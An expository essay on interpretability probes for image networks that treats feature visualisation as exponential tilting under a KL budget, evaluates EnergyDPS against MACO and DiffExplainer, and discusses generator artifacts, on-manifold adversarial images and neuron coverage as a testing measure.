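The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p is the average, over images drawn from q, of the logarithm of how much more probable each image is under q than under p. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If one photograph in 50 shows a dog, a q that consists of exactly these photographs makes each of them 50 times more probable, so the divergence is log 50, or about 3.9 nats using natural logarithms. The measure is not symmetric. It stays finite if q leaves out most kinds of photograph, but it is infinite if q produces images that have zero probability under p.

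The cheapest q that reaches the required activation is

q_β(x) = p(x) · e^(β·a(x)) / Z(β), with Z(β) = E_p[ e^(β·a(x)) ]

This operation is called exponential tilting, and Z(β) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other distribution does better, take any q and work out its divergence from q_β. Since log q_β = log p + β·a − log Z, the result rearranges to

KL(q‖p) = β · E_q[a] − log Z(β) + KL(q‖q_β)

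The average activation E_q[a] is at least m, and the last term is never negative. The objective is therefore at least β·m − log Z(β), and only q_β, with β chosen so that its average activation is exactly m, reaches this bound.

Suppose 90% of photographs give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2, for an average of 0.11. With β = 2.3, tilting multiplies the three shares by about 1, 10 and 100. Dividing by their sum, Z = 2.8, gives new shares of 32%, 32% and 36%. The average activation rises to 1.04, and the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of 1.36 nats from the original.

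Tilting depends only on the activation, so two photographs that excite the unit equally keep their relative probability. If a unit responds to birds and ignores branches, the tilted distribution shows birds on branches as often as bird photographs do. Bringing back the branch is therefore an intended result of the formulation, because removing it would add nats of divergence from the distribution of photographs without increasing the activation.

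The number β measures how much realism is lost, in nats per unit of activation, when the target m rises slightly. Because β rises with m, each further increase of the same size loses more realism than the last. If m is below the average activation for ordinary photographs, β is zero and q equals p. Otherwise a computer can find β by repeatedly halving an interval, because a larger β never lowers the average activation.

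If the activation is log p(y | x) for a class y and β is 1, the tilted distribution is proportional to p(x) · p(y | x), and so to p(x | y) by Bayes' rule. β corresponds to the guidance scale η. Nguyen and colleagues had already described this case in 2019, with a sampler that follows the gradients of log p(x) and log p(y | x) and adds random noise at every step. Without the noise, the same steps would climb to a single most probable image.

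### A Gaussian example

Let p be a standard Gaussian, so that each coordinate of the image varies independently with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the unit be linear, a(x) = w·x, with a weight vector w of length 1. The activation then also has mean 0 and variance 1. Tilting shifts the distribution by β along w without changing its shape. Since log Z(β) is β²/2, a target mean activation of 3 requires β = 3 and gives a KL divergence from p of 3 × 3 − 4.5 = 4.5 nats. Raising the target to 3.1 increases the divergence to about 4.8 nats, close to the increase of β × 0.1 = 0.3 expected for a small change in the target.

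An alternative to tilting is to keep only the images whose activation exceeds some threshold, which Zhou and colleagues call a hard constraint. To reach an average activation of 3, the threshold must be about 2.69. Only one image in 283 exceeds it, so each remaining image becomes 283 times more probable, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is log 283, about 5.6 nats. That is 1.1 nats more than with tilting at the same average activation.

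The surviving images also cluster near the threshold, with half of them within 0.22 of it, which Zhou and colleagues call boundary bias. A small change in the target therefore replaces many of them. Moving the average from 3 to 3.1 shifts 28% of the probability under the hard constraint and 4% under tilting. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the divergence between two thresholded distributions can be infinite however close the thresholds are. An infinite divergence can reflect a tiny difference, though, because dropping a single image in a million is enough to cause it.

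In their own two-dimensional test, which used four clusters of points instead of images, the results under the hard constraint and under tilting sometimes differed only slightly. At the lowest of three target levels, 1.03% of the points above the threshold lay in a narrow band next to it under the hard constraint, compared with 1.01% under tilting. At the highest level, the figures were 1.86% and 0.83%.

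Real pixels are not independent, and accounting for this reduces fine patterning. If p is a Gaussian in which waves of different frequencies have different variances, tilting moves each wave by β times its weight times its variance. Photographs have about 10,000 times less power at 100 cycles than at one cycle, so a fine wave moves only 1/10,000 as far as a coarse wave with the same weight. Weighted Fourier coordinates scale the steps of plain gradient ascent in the same ratio, but that scaling affects the path of the search, whereas the variances in p affect the solution itself.

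### One image or many

Now let the Gaussian have 10,000 dimensions. Under the tilted distribution, the most probable image is 3w, which has length 3. A typical sample has length about 100, because each of the 10,000 coordinates adds about 1 to the squared length. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound that puts the chance of a sample being shorter than 50 below 10⁻⁶¹⁰.

Penalised optimisation finds this improbable point. Maximising a(x) − λ·‖x‖²/2 with λ = ⅓ gives x = 3w. Its activation is 3, the same as the samples' average, but its components are zero in every direction that the unit ignores. Someone who took it for a typical image that excites the unit would conclude that such images are almost blank. Small random errors in the optimisation would not move the result to the typical samples, which are about 100 away.

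Zhou and colleagues take this as a reason to show samples instead of an optimum. But in this example the optimum, though unrepresentative, better explains what the unit computes, because it is a clean picture of the unit's weights. In a typical sample, the same pattern makes up 0.09% of the squared length, which is too little to see. One would have to average about 1,100 samples before the pattern was as strong as the remaining noise.

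Sampling works better than optimisation when a unit responds to several things, because a single optimised image can show only one of them. Zhou and colleagues found such a feature in DINOv3. At low activations, their generated images contained green, court-like surfaces and line markings, usually without a clear ball. At high activations, they all contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. An optimised image would probably have shown the ball and missed the court. Samples at a single high target activation would have much the same bias, so finding the court depended on trying several targets.

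The Gaussian description is only partly right for photographs, because their log-densities vary far more than those of Gaussian samples. Guth and colleagues attribute this to a very tight inverse relationship between density and volume. Plain images have high density but occupy little volume, while textured images have low density but occupy a lot, so both kinds are common. Photographs therefore do not all lie in one thin shell.

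The most probable images are still unrepresentative. Karczewski and colleagues used a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 to compare their high-density images with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher density. The steering produced blank images when it began at a high noise level, cartoons when it began at a moderate level, and blurred pictures when it began at a low level.

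### Dataset search, penalties and prompts

The framework assigns a different bias to each of the older methods.

Dataset search uses real photographs, so its images are realistic but limited in number. If a million photographs have activations a that follow a standard Gaussian, weighting them by e^(3a), for a target of 3, leaves a collection worth about 120 independent samples of the tilted distribution. For a target of 4, the same formula gives 0.1, so in practice a handful of photographs carry nearly all the weight. Zhou and colleagues describe this as winner-takes-most behaviour. The boundary bias they describe fits actual practice less well, since researchers usually look at the few highest activations, not a random selection above a threshold.

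Real photographs, however many there are, can also be too varied in content to explain a unit. Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe a sparse autoencoder feature in Stable Diffusion whose top dataset examples had no apparent concept in common. Images optimised for the same feature showed diagonal compositions, whatever the random seed or denoising step.

Penalised optimisation has two biases. It returns a peak instead of samples, and it replaces the distribution of photographs with the one the penalty implies, which is proportional to e^(−λR(x)).

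Zhou and colleagues compared this method with dataset search and their own sampler on the four clusters of points. At matched activation, their sampler stayed closest to the original distribution. The comparison was hardly fair, because the penalty they gave the optimisation rewarded points for lying further up the vertical axis, a direction unrelated to the clusters, while their sampler received the exact gradient of the log-density. The result confirms that a bad prior gives bad samples, but it can't show how bad a prior total variation is for photographs.

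Prompt search restricts q to the distributions that some prompt can produce. By the identity above, the best prompt's distribution has a higher objective value than the tilted distribution, and the excess is at least the divergence of the prompt's distribution from the tilted one. Zhou and colleagues call this a prompt information bottleneck. The theorem holds for any restriction on q, including the hard threshold, where the excess was 1.1 nats. The size of the excess for prompts doesn't follow from the theorem and has to be measured in experiments.

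The bottleneck clearly limited DEXTER, which searches only real words. On a DINOv3 feature that seemed to respond to wing-like shapes, its best result had an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer, whose invented words can encode more, reached activations close to those of the other methods. But its images often showed different things from the photographs that activated the feature most, so the bottleneck affected the content of its images more than their activations.

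A different problem arises when a method adds a second objective, such as a class score or a match with a text. The solution then becomes proportional to

p(x) · e^(β·a(x) + η·f(x))

where f is the added objective and η its weight. If f is independent of the unit and follows a standard Gaussian, requiring an average of 2 for it adds 2 nats and changes the images in ways the unit has nothing to do with. Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the effect by combining a DINOv3 feature with CLIP's score for a description of a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the content of the pictures changed markedly. Rewarding similarity to a reference photograph made the samples copy that photograph.

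They accept that an added objective is appropriate when the aim is to explain a decision about a class. For a class unit, it may not be an addition, because the class score is the activation. A counterfactual image also has to resemble a given photograph by definition. The criticism applies to probes that claim to show only an internal feature.

### EnergyDPS

Zhou and colleagues sample from the tilted distribution using energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling, or EnergyDPS. It uses a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, without text prompts, and adds the gradient of the feature's activation on the predicted clean image at every denoising step. Fresh noise at each step makes the results vary.

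A sampler with the correct guidance at every noise level would provably draw exactly from the tilted distribution. EnergyDPS substitutes the activation on the predicted image for that guidance. Learning the correct guidance would require training another network for every feature and every β, which is impractical for thousands of features. EnergyDPS also switches the guidance off when the activation passes a preset cap. This prevents extreme images, but even with the correct guidance the method would no longer sample the tilted distribution.

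Some evidence suggests that the approximation is poor. The underlying sampler, DPS, comes from image restoration. In *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested it by enlarging ImageNet photographs eightfold, a task with many possible answers. With guidance strong enough to give good images, DPS's steps were further from those of StableSR, a model trained for the task, than were the steps of a diffusion model that ignored the small photograph. Over 50 samples, pixels varied by 0.0453 on average with DPS and by 0.3939 with StableSR. (The paper also gives 0.3939 for an unrelated quantity, so one of the two may be a copying error, but the sample images also vary less with DPS.) Xu and colleagues conclude that DPS comes closer to finding the most probable image than to sampling.

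If the same held for EnergyDPS, it would partly return to the single peaks it was meant to replace. But its loss of variety may be milder, because one activation constrains the result far less tightly than a small photograph does. Zhou and colleagues don't report how varied their images are for each feature.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 randomly chosen features with high activations from a middle layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3. The features came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained on a million ImageNet images. The score for a feature was 0.3 times its highest activation anywhere in the image plus 0.7 times its average activation over all positions. They adjusted each method until its images produced activations close to those of the four best photographs. QualiCLIP and NRQM estimate image quality without a reference picture, and higher is better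 for both. The interpretability score runs from 1 to 4.

| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Interpretability (human) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 1.92 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 1.95 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 2.92 | 96 |

EnergyDPS clearly leads on QualiCLIP but ties with DiffExplainer on NRQM. In a later layer, however, its QualiCLIP score was almost the same as MACO's (0.428 against 0.427). EnergyDPS needed 14.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, against 7.8 for MACO and 26.5 for DiffExplainer. Searching ImageNet took 4,252 seconds for one feature, but a single pass through the photographs can record every feature, so the time per feature falls quickly as more features are recorded.

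For the interpretability scores, four people and two language models looked at sets of four images without knowing the method, described what the images had in common, and rated how clearly it showed. GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS 2.90, MACO 2.09 and DiffExplainer 2.14, while Gemini-3-flash-lite gave them 3.09, 2.57 and 1.90 respectively. The descriptions also agreed slightly better for EnergyDPS.

The human averages in the table match the scores of only the first three people. The averages for all four are 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer, so EnergyDPS stays first and MACO moves ahead of DiffExplainer. The lead of EnergyDPS over MACO depends heavily on one person, who gave MACO 1.02 and EnergyDPS 3.57. The other three also rated EnergyDPS higher, by 0.13, 0.34 and 0.42. Its lead over DiffExplainer is much more consistent, ranging from 0.46 to 1.42 across the four people.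 No one rated the photographs from the dataset search, although photographs had helped people more than synthetic images in the earlier studies by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues.

The choice of unit mattered about as much as the choice of method. GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS images of 100 single neurons an average rating of 2.24, compared with 2.90 for the features. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one neuron often mixes several concepts.

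### Whether closeness means interpretability

The formulation is limited by the quality of its two measures. Zhou and colleagues write that interpretability is not the same as visual realism. They use photographs as the reference because people can interpret them and the network learnt from them. For raw data that people can't interpret, such as seismic waves, Zhou and colleagues would measure closeness to something derived from the data, like a map of the ground.

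Even for photographs, a small divergence does not make a feature visible. In the Gaussian example, the tilted distribution is the closest possible to p, but the pattern is almost invisible in its samples. It is the closest because it changes only the activation, and a viewer may need a larger change to notice anything.

Divergence is also a property of a whole distribution, whereas a person sees only four pictures. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) argues that zero divergence guarantees perfect realism but is stricter than most purposes require, because it corresponds to an observer with unlimited examples. It also regards most quality scores that need no reference picture as neither necessary nor sufficient for realism. QualiCLIP and NRQM are both no-reference scores.

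An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how little we can learn about a probe from those scores. They replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, which is a strange choice for showing tennis balls or mesh textures. The new model still scored well. Its QualiCLIP score fell from 0.579 to 0.479 but stayed above those of MACO and DiffExplainer, and its NRQM score hardly changed, from 6.78 to 6.74.

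They also measured how much the images differed from unguided ones, using the kernel inception distance, which compares two sets of images. For one feature, the distance was 0.3 without guidance and rose to 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7 at average activations of 6.2, 10.3 and 16.2. This confirms that realism falls as activation rises. But the increase in distance per unit of activation fell from about 4.8 between the first two of these activations to 2.6 between the last two, whereas in the theory it can only rise. The distance is not a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so these results don't contradict the theory, but they can't be used to estimate β.

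### Whether activation means faithfulness

A set of images can reach a target average activation even if many of them don't activate the feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 15 on one photograph in a million and 0 on the rest. If the target average is 7.5, the solution that loses the least realism makes half the samples show the feature and leaves the other half as ordinary photographs without it. Features from sparse autoencoders come close to this case. For the feature in the distance measurements, the average activation on unguided images was 0.001. Only a target near the top of the range ensures that nearly every sample shows the feature, and with such a target, tilting and thresholding give almost the same images.

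Images with equal activation can also give different evidence about a feature. Under the score used in the test, an activation of 50 at one of the 256 positions counts as much as an activation of 15 everywhere, although the first suggests a small object and the second a texture. The MACO and EnergyDPS images count as about equally faithful because their activations match, even where they look nothing alike. Matching the activation makes a comparison of clarity fairer, but it doesn't show which image more closely resembles what excites the feature in photographs. The raters scored how clear the common concept was, without any check that it was the right one. Asking them to predict which new photographs excite the feature would have tested both the clarity and the correctness of the concept.

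Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss evidence that is unnatural but important to the model. Under their formula, if one kind of image is rarer than another by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, it becomes equally common in the tilted distribution only when its activation is higher by 230/β, which is 77 when β = 3. An unnatural pattern can therefore still become common in the tilted distribution if the network responds to it strongly enough.

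In practice, the penalty for unrealistic images is uncertain because it depends on probabilities in regions where the diffusion model had few or no training examples. Guth and colleagues trained a network on artificial data with 1,000 dimensions to estimate the gradient of the log-density at a single noise level. Its estimates were accurate where the data lay and wrong elsewhere. Diffusion models are trained at many noise levels, which helps, but heavy noise also hides the fine patterns that an unconstrained probe would contain.

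## Generated images that look natural but are not

Probes made with an image generator often look like photographs, but treating them as photographs confuses three claims. An image looks natural if people take it for a photograph. It lies in a generator's range if some input makes the generator produce it. Only a whole set of images can be distributed like photographs, and it must contain each kind of content, texture and noise about as often as photographs do.

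Real photographs show that one of these claims can be true of an image while another is false. They are distributed like photographs by definition, but Stable Diffusion's decoder probably can't produce most of them exactly. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) encoded and decoded ImageNet photographs, and the results typically differed from the originals by about 5% of the brightness range. Photographs don't always look natural either. When eight people judged whether images were original or modified, they called 8.5% of the unmodified ones modified.

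### Adversarial images in the generator's range

Shaar and colleagues then searched the decoder's codes for images that a ResNet-50 would misclassify. Encoding and decoding alone caused errors on about 10% of images, averaged over nine classifiers. After the search, the ResNet-50 misclassified every image, and eight classifiers not used in the search misclassified between 71% and 96% of them. The perturbations were mostly at low frequencies, much more so than those from methods that adjust pixels. A probe without fine patterning can therefore still have adversarial effects.

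Coarse perturbations are also harder to filter out. One defence filters images much as ACE does, by adding noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. With this defence, 64% of the images still fooled the classifiers, compared with at most 36% for seven other attack methods. Light noise leaves coarse waves visible, which may explain the difference.

However, the eight participants judged only 19% of these images to be original, compared with 91.5% of unmodified photographs. For DiffAttack, an earlier method based on a diffusion model, the figure was 57%, but its images fooled the other classifiers less often. Although the study with people was small, the gap between 19% and 91.5% is large enough to show that an image in the decoder's range can look unnatural.

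The decoder is only one part of Stable Diffusion, and the search may have found codes that the diffusion model would almost never produce. Work with complete diffusion models suggests that they don't exclude adversarial images either. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes a method that succeeded almost every time against leading robust classifiers. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports that X-rays altered by a diffusion model kept their overall anatomy but reduced classifiers' performance more than pixel-based attacks did. However, a changed answer is only an error if the correct diagnosis stayed the same. A diffusion model can realistically add or remove a sign of disease when it redraws a lung, and then the classifier would be right to change its answer.

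### Artifact or ordinary error

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, build this condition into their definition. An image x̃ on the manifold is adversarial for a classifier f if

f(x̃) ≠ y, although p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′

where y is the original class and p is the true distribution of labels. In other words, the classifier changes its answer while the original class remains the most probable one. To keep the class fixed in practice, they used a separate generator for each class.

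Their cleanest test used letters from 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, rotated, sheared and scaled. Because they made the images themselves, they knew the manifold exactly. Ordinary adversarial perturbations left it almost at right angles, and the closest point on the manifold to a perturbed letter was nearly always the original letter. Adversarial images also existed on the manifold but were harder to find. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, where generators had to learn the manifold, the on-manifold changes included a missing tail on an 8 and a missing collar on a pullover.

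When Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the classifier made fewer errors on test images, and attacks on the manifold succeeded less often. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. The researchers conclude that adversarial images on the manifold are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that a test set measures. The evidence is strongest for the letters. The learned manifolds were approximate, and most of the generated adversarial faces were not very realistic.

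A theorem shows why a search can find such images so easily. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator turns codes of d independent Gaussian numbers into images, and that moving the code by a distance of 1 moves the image by at most L. Let r be the distance from an image to the nearest generated image that the classifier labels differently. If no class covers more than half of the images, then

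P(r ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²))

For η = 2L the right-hand side is 0.83, so at least 83% of images lie within a distance of 2L of an image with a different label. If L = 1 and images are scaled to have the same typical length as their codes, about √d, this distance is about 3% of an image's length for d = 4,096 and 20% for d = 100. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) derives bounds of this type for class-conditional generators without requiring them to be smooth.

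The theorem holds for any classifier, including a person. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes don't fool human vision, then smooth generators with high-dimensional codes cannot be an accurate model of natural images. The theorem also counts label changes that are correct, so it does not by itself prove that errors are close by.

The inequality behind it can be applied to errors, though, if each class has its own generator. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share e of the images of one class. The share of codes within a distance s of a misclassified one is then at least

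Φ( Φ⁻¹(e) + s )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For e = 1%, Φ⁻¹(e) is −2.33, so at least half of the codes lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. A typical code with 4,096 numbers has length 64, which makes these distances small. In the ten-dimensional code spaces that Stutz and colleagues learned, a typical code has length 3.2, and the same distances are large.

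When a network misclassifies a realistic image that still shows its original class, the error is therefore real, not an artifact of the method. But a classifier that is right 99% of the time can have such an error near almost every image, so finding one is little evidence of how often the network goes wrong. This also reconciles Stutz and colleagues with Bender and colleagues, who treat similar changes in the predicted class as accidents. To find out whether an error is isolated, one can generate images of the same content at random, without searching for errors, and count how many the network gets wrong.

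### Traces that networks detect

Even without a search, generated images differ from photographs in ways that are easy to miss. In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured texture with a network trained to tell real textures from synthetic ones and to detect damaged regions in photographs. They compared 50,000 images from each of 12 generators with a reference set from ImageNet. The distance from the reference set was 0.105 for a second set of real photographs and 0.44 to 1.33 for the generators.

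FID can miss this difference. One generator's images were as close to the reference set by FID as the real photographs were (1.48 against 1.49), but their texture distance was nine times as large. Xu, Cui and colleagues also asked 24 people which of two images had the more realistic texture. A good distance should be lower for images that people find more realistic, so its correlation with their ranking should be negative. The correlation was −0.75 for the texture distance and +0.47 for FID. A good FID score for a set of probes is therefore weak evidence that their textures resemble those of photographs.

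The differences were also larger in the main object, which matters most for probes. The main object scored slightly higher for texture than the background in real photographs, but lower in the images from all 12 generators.

A network can pick up such differences without being trained to. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) computed the directions in which CLIP's embeddings of human-made and generated paintings varied most. The two groups separated substantially along the first two directions. The separation survived conversion to grey and a reduction to 112 by 112 pixels, so it does not depend mainly on colour or very fine detail. It doesn't depend on the whole composition either. A simple classifier trained on embeddings of cropped paintings was 94% accurate when the crops were 40% as wide as the painting's shorter side, but close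 to chance at 10%.

Asperti found that the generated paintings had stronger contrasts at every scale, but this explained only part of the separation. He also moved four generated images a long way along the leading direction with changes of at most 5% of the brightness range, which left them looking almost the same. In the directions that separate the two groups, CLIP is therefore very sensitive to changes that people hardly notice.

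Some of the separation between human and generated paintings may come from how the images were captured and saved. Human paintings reach a dataset through a camera or scanner, while generated ones do not. Asperti tried to exclude effects of file format by saving every image again as a PNG, which left the embeddings unchanged. But PNG is lossless, so it preserves any damage from earlier compression, and this result was to be expected either way. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), saving the same 80 photographs in different sizes and with different compression methods typically shifted a score for "generated" by 0.91 standard deviations. The separation between paintings survives shrinking, which counts against compression as the whole explanation. Asperti leaves open whether photographs and generated photographs separate in the same way.

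Vision-language models can also detect generated portraits, but a high detection rate means little without the error rate on real photographs. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Fable 5 recognised every generated portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs generated. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" for 87% of all images.

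### When the tested network responds to the traces

Such traces can change what a network does in an unrelated task. In *Invisible Relevance Bias*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied models that search for images matching a caption. They paired each photograph with a Stable Diffusion image of similar content and put both in the collection being searched. People found the photograph more relevant in 46% of pairs from one dataset, the generated image in 14%, and neither in 40%, but most of the models tended to rank the generated image higher. FLAVA put the generated image first for 61% of captions and the photograph first for 9%. For BEIT-3, the two figures were almost equal at 39.8%.

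Xu, Deng and colleagues traced the preference to a fairly consistent shift in the embeddings of generated images. When they applied the same shift to the embeddings of photographs, the preference switched to the photographs. A weakness is that they had generated several candidates for each photograph and used a version of CLIP to choose the closest, which may have favoured images that vision-language models represent particularly clearly.

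The consequences for a probe depend on whether the traces vary. Suppose the activation of a unit is

a(x) = c(x) + b · t(x)

where c is the response to the visible content, t is the strength of the generator's traces, and b is the unit's sensitivity to them. If t is the same for every generated image, it adds a constant. The gradient and the ranking of generated images stay the same, but comparisons with photographs become misleading. For example, if a photograph of water gives 5, an ordinary generated picture of the same scene gives 6, and an optimised one gives 9, then only 3 of the 4 points gained over the photograph come from the search.

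If t varies, the search can raise the activation by strengthening the traces. People looking at the probe would then attribute the response to the visible object, even though it came partly from, say, unusually strong contrast. A counterfactual has a similar problem, because the original came from a camera and the altered version from a generator. The remedy is to reconstruct the original with the same generator, without changing its content, and check that the network's decision stays the same. The files should also match in size and compression.

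### Where the content comes from

A generator might also supply the content of a probe. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, tested this for the first method to search the codes of a deep image generator. Their generator G had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet. To visualise a unit, they looked for the code y that maximises

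a(G(y)) − λ · ‖y‖

with λ = 0.005, and kept each number in the code within the range typical of photographs. The results were far more realistic than earlier probes. But the researchers had also chosen the settings that gave the best-looking images, so it was fair to ask how much of the realism reflected the tested network.

For the control, they trained three new networks, each on 2,000 classes, half containing ordinary ImageNet photographs and half containing altered ones. They cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. They used the same generator throughout and did not train it on altered images. The probes for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal.

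A similar test concerned pose. Some probes showed a whole object, such as a table lamp, while others showed only part of an object or a patch of fur. The researchers took five classes whose probes rarely showed the whole object and moved the photographs with a standard view into separate classes. These were only 2% of the school bus photographs and 3% of the tabby cat photographs. After a network was trained on the new classes, the probes for the standard views showed whole buses and cats.

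These controls show that the generator alone does not determine shape, colour and sharpness. But they were easy tests in one respect. If the ordinary and altered classes covered the same objects, the network had to learn the alteration to tell an ordinary goldfish from a cut-up one, which ordinary training does not require. The evidence also consists only of example images of class units, without measurements.

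The controls do not show whether the generator adds things that usually accompany an object. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a probe for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the network has learned to pay attention to grass. But like the branch under the bird, the grass could have come from the generator's training photographs. A better test would train a network on mowers pasted onto random backgrounds and check whether the grass disappears from the probe.

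The result may also not hold for other generators. This one could draw cut-up objects although it had not been trained on any, so its prior was fairly weak. A stronger prior might draw the objects whole and hide what the network had learned. Image quality fell when the researchers visualised GoogLeNet and ResNet, whose architectures differ from CaffeNet's, so worse images for one network do not show that it has learned worse features.

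Among diffusion-based methods, the nearest equivalents are tests with planted biases. For example, Pennisi and colleagues planted a link between age and ethnicity, and Bender and colleagues planted a copyright tag. But faces of a certain ethnicity are easy for a generator to draw, so these tests do not show whether a diffusion model would draw cut-up objects when guided by a network trained on them.

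### Separating the generator from the network

A more general check is to change the generator and the tested network in turn. Suppose that for one network, 80% of the probes for "bee" contain flowers with one generator and 70% with another, while for a second network the figures are 20% and 10%. Changing the network makes a difference of 60 points and changing the generator a difference of 10, so the flowers mostly reflect the network. If changing the network made no difference, the flowers would come from the generators or the prompt. A run without any tested network is a useful baseline, and comparison with it exposed the influence of DVCE's robust helper.

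The two generators should be trained on different photographs, because otherwise both may add the same details, such as grass. Zhou and colleagues met this condition when they replaced an ImageNet model with one trained on faces. Checking whether the probes still show the same feature would require people to describe what each set of images has in common without knowing which generator made it.

Real photographs provide the most direct check because they don't involve a generator. Augustin and colleagues used them to confirm CLIP's errors on bridges and spoons. For the lawn mower, one could photograph the same machine on grass and on a driveway and compare the activations. If the activations differ, the finding holds whether or not the probe that suggested it was faithful. If they don't, the probe may have been unfaithful, or the photographs may lack the detail that activates the unit.

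Photographs from the web are less reliable than they used to be, since many images there now come from generators. The search tool may also rank generated images above real ones, as most of the models tested by Xu, Deng and colleagues did. A confirmation could then depend on the same traces it was meant to exclude. Collections made before image generators became common avoid this problem, as do newly taken photographs.

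## Coverage: which behaviours a realistic probe can reach

Researchers can use photographs to confirm or refute a possible finding, but only after a probe has led them to it. Coverage is the share of a network's possible behaviours that a set of probes can bring out. Researchers measure three different quantities and call each of them coverage.

Activation coverage is the range of activations the probes can produce in a unit. Suppose a unit reaches 15 on the best photograph, 20 on the best image a generator can make, and 60 on the best image from an unconstrained search. The realistic probes then cover a third of the known range, and pushing the activation higher reduces realism at the rate β of the tilted distribution. Input coverage is the variety of the images tried, for example the average perceptual distance between them. Fault coverage is the number of distinct faults found, ideally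 as a share of all the network's faults, though that total is unknown unless someone planted them.

Each of these can rise without the others. Ten thousand varied photographs that the network classifies correctly give wide input coverage and reveal no faults. A thousand attacks on one photograph may produce a thousand misclassifications but add hardly any variety and reveal perhaps only one underlying fault. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for test sets in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*. A set of only edge cases can reveal many faults while leaving most ordinary cases untested.

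### Neuron coverage

Software engineers measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements that their tests execute, because an error in a line that no test runs can't show up. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, looked for an equivalent for neural networks. Code coverage itself was useless. For most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed all of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They therefore counted neurons:

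NC(T) = (neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (all neurons)

T is the set of test images, t is a threshold, and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on image x, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

Take a network with four neurons and two test images.

| Image | "Red" | "Nose" | "Wheel" | "Headlight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red car | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A pale face | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

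With t = 0.5, the car image alone covers three of the four neurons, or 75%, and adding the face brings coverage to 100%. With t = 0.75, the headlight neuron no longer counts as covered, and the two images together cover 75%. Coverage therefore depends on t, which nobody has a principled way to choose.

Neuron coverage measures only whether each neuron has been active at some point, but many faults probably depend on combinations of neurons. Pei and colleagues motivated the measure with the example of a network that mistakes a face with a red nose, such as a clown's, for a car. The two images above give full coverage, though neither shows a red nose, and they produce at most two of the 16 possible on-off patterns of four neurons.

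DeepXplore changed images both to raise neuron coverage and to make several networks disagree, which exposes likely errors without anyone labelling the images. It found thousands of errors, including one in which a driving network that had steered correctly turned into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker. Because DeepXplore combined the two goals, these errors alone do not show how much the coverage goal contributed.

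### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the coverage goal more directly. They took two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that rewards spreading activation evenly over a layer's neurons. By varying the term's weight, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks. They then checked whether sets with higher neuron coverage were better in three respects.

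They computed 64 correlations between coverage and each of three measures. For the attack's success, only 2 of the 64 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. For naturalness, measured by FID and a similar score, 1 was strongly positive and 44 were negative. For how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes, 3 were strongly positive and 21 were negative.

The answers are uneven because some classes activate more neurons than others. The easiest way to raise coverage is therefore to make every image resemble those classes. In one test, Harel-Canada and colleagues began with equal numbers of each handwritten digit and raised coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8, the digit whose images activate the most neurons.

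The result for faults is harder to interpret. As the weight of the coverage term rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%, but some loss is expected whenever a search has a second goal. The experiment is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, but weaker evidence against a test set that happens to have high coverage. It also counted every successful attack as a separate defect, even when many exploited the same weakness.

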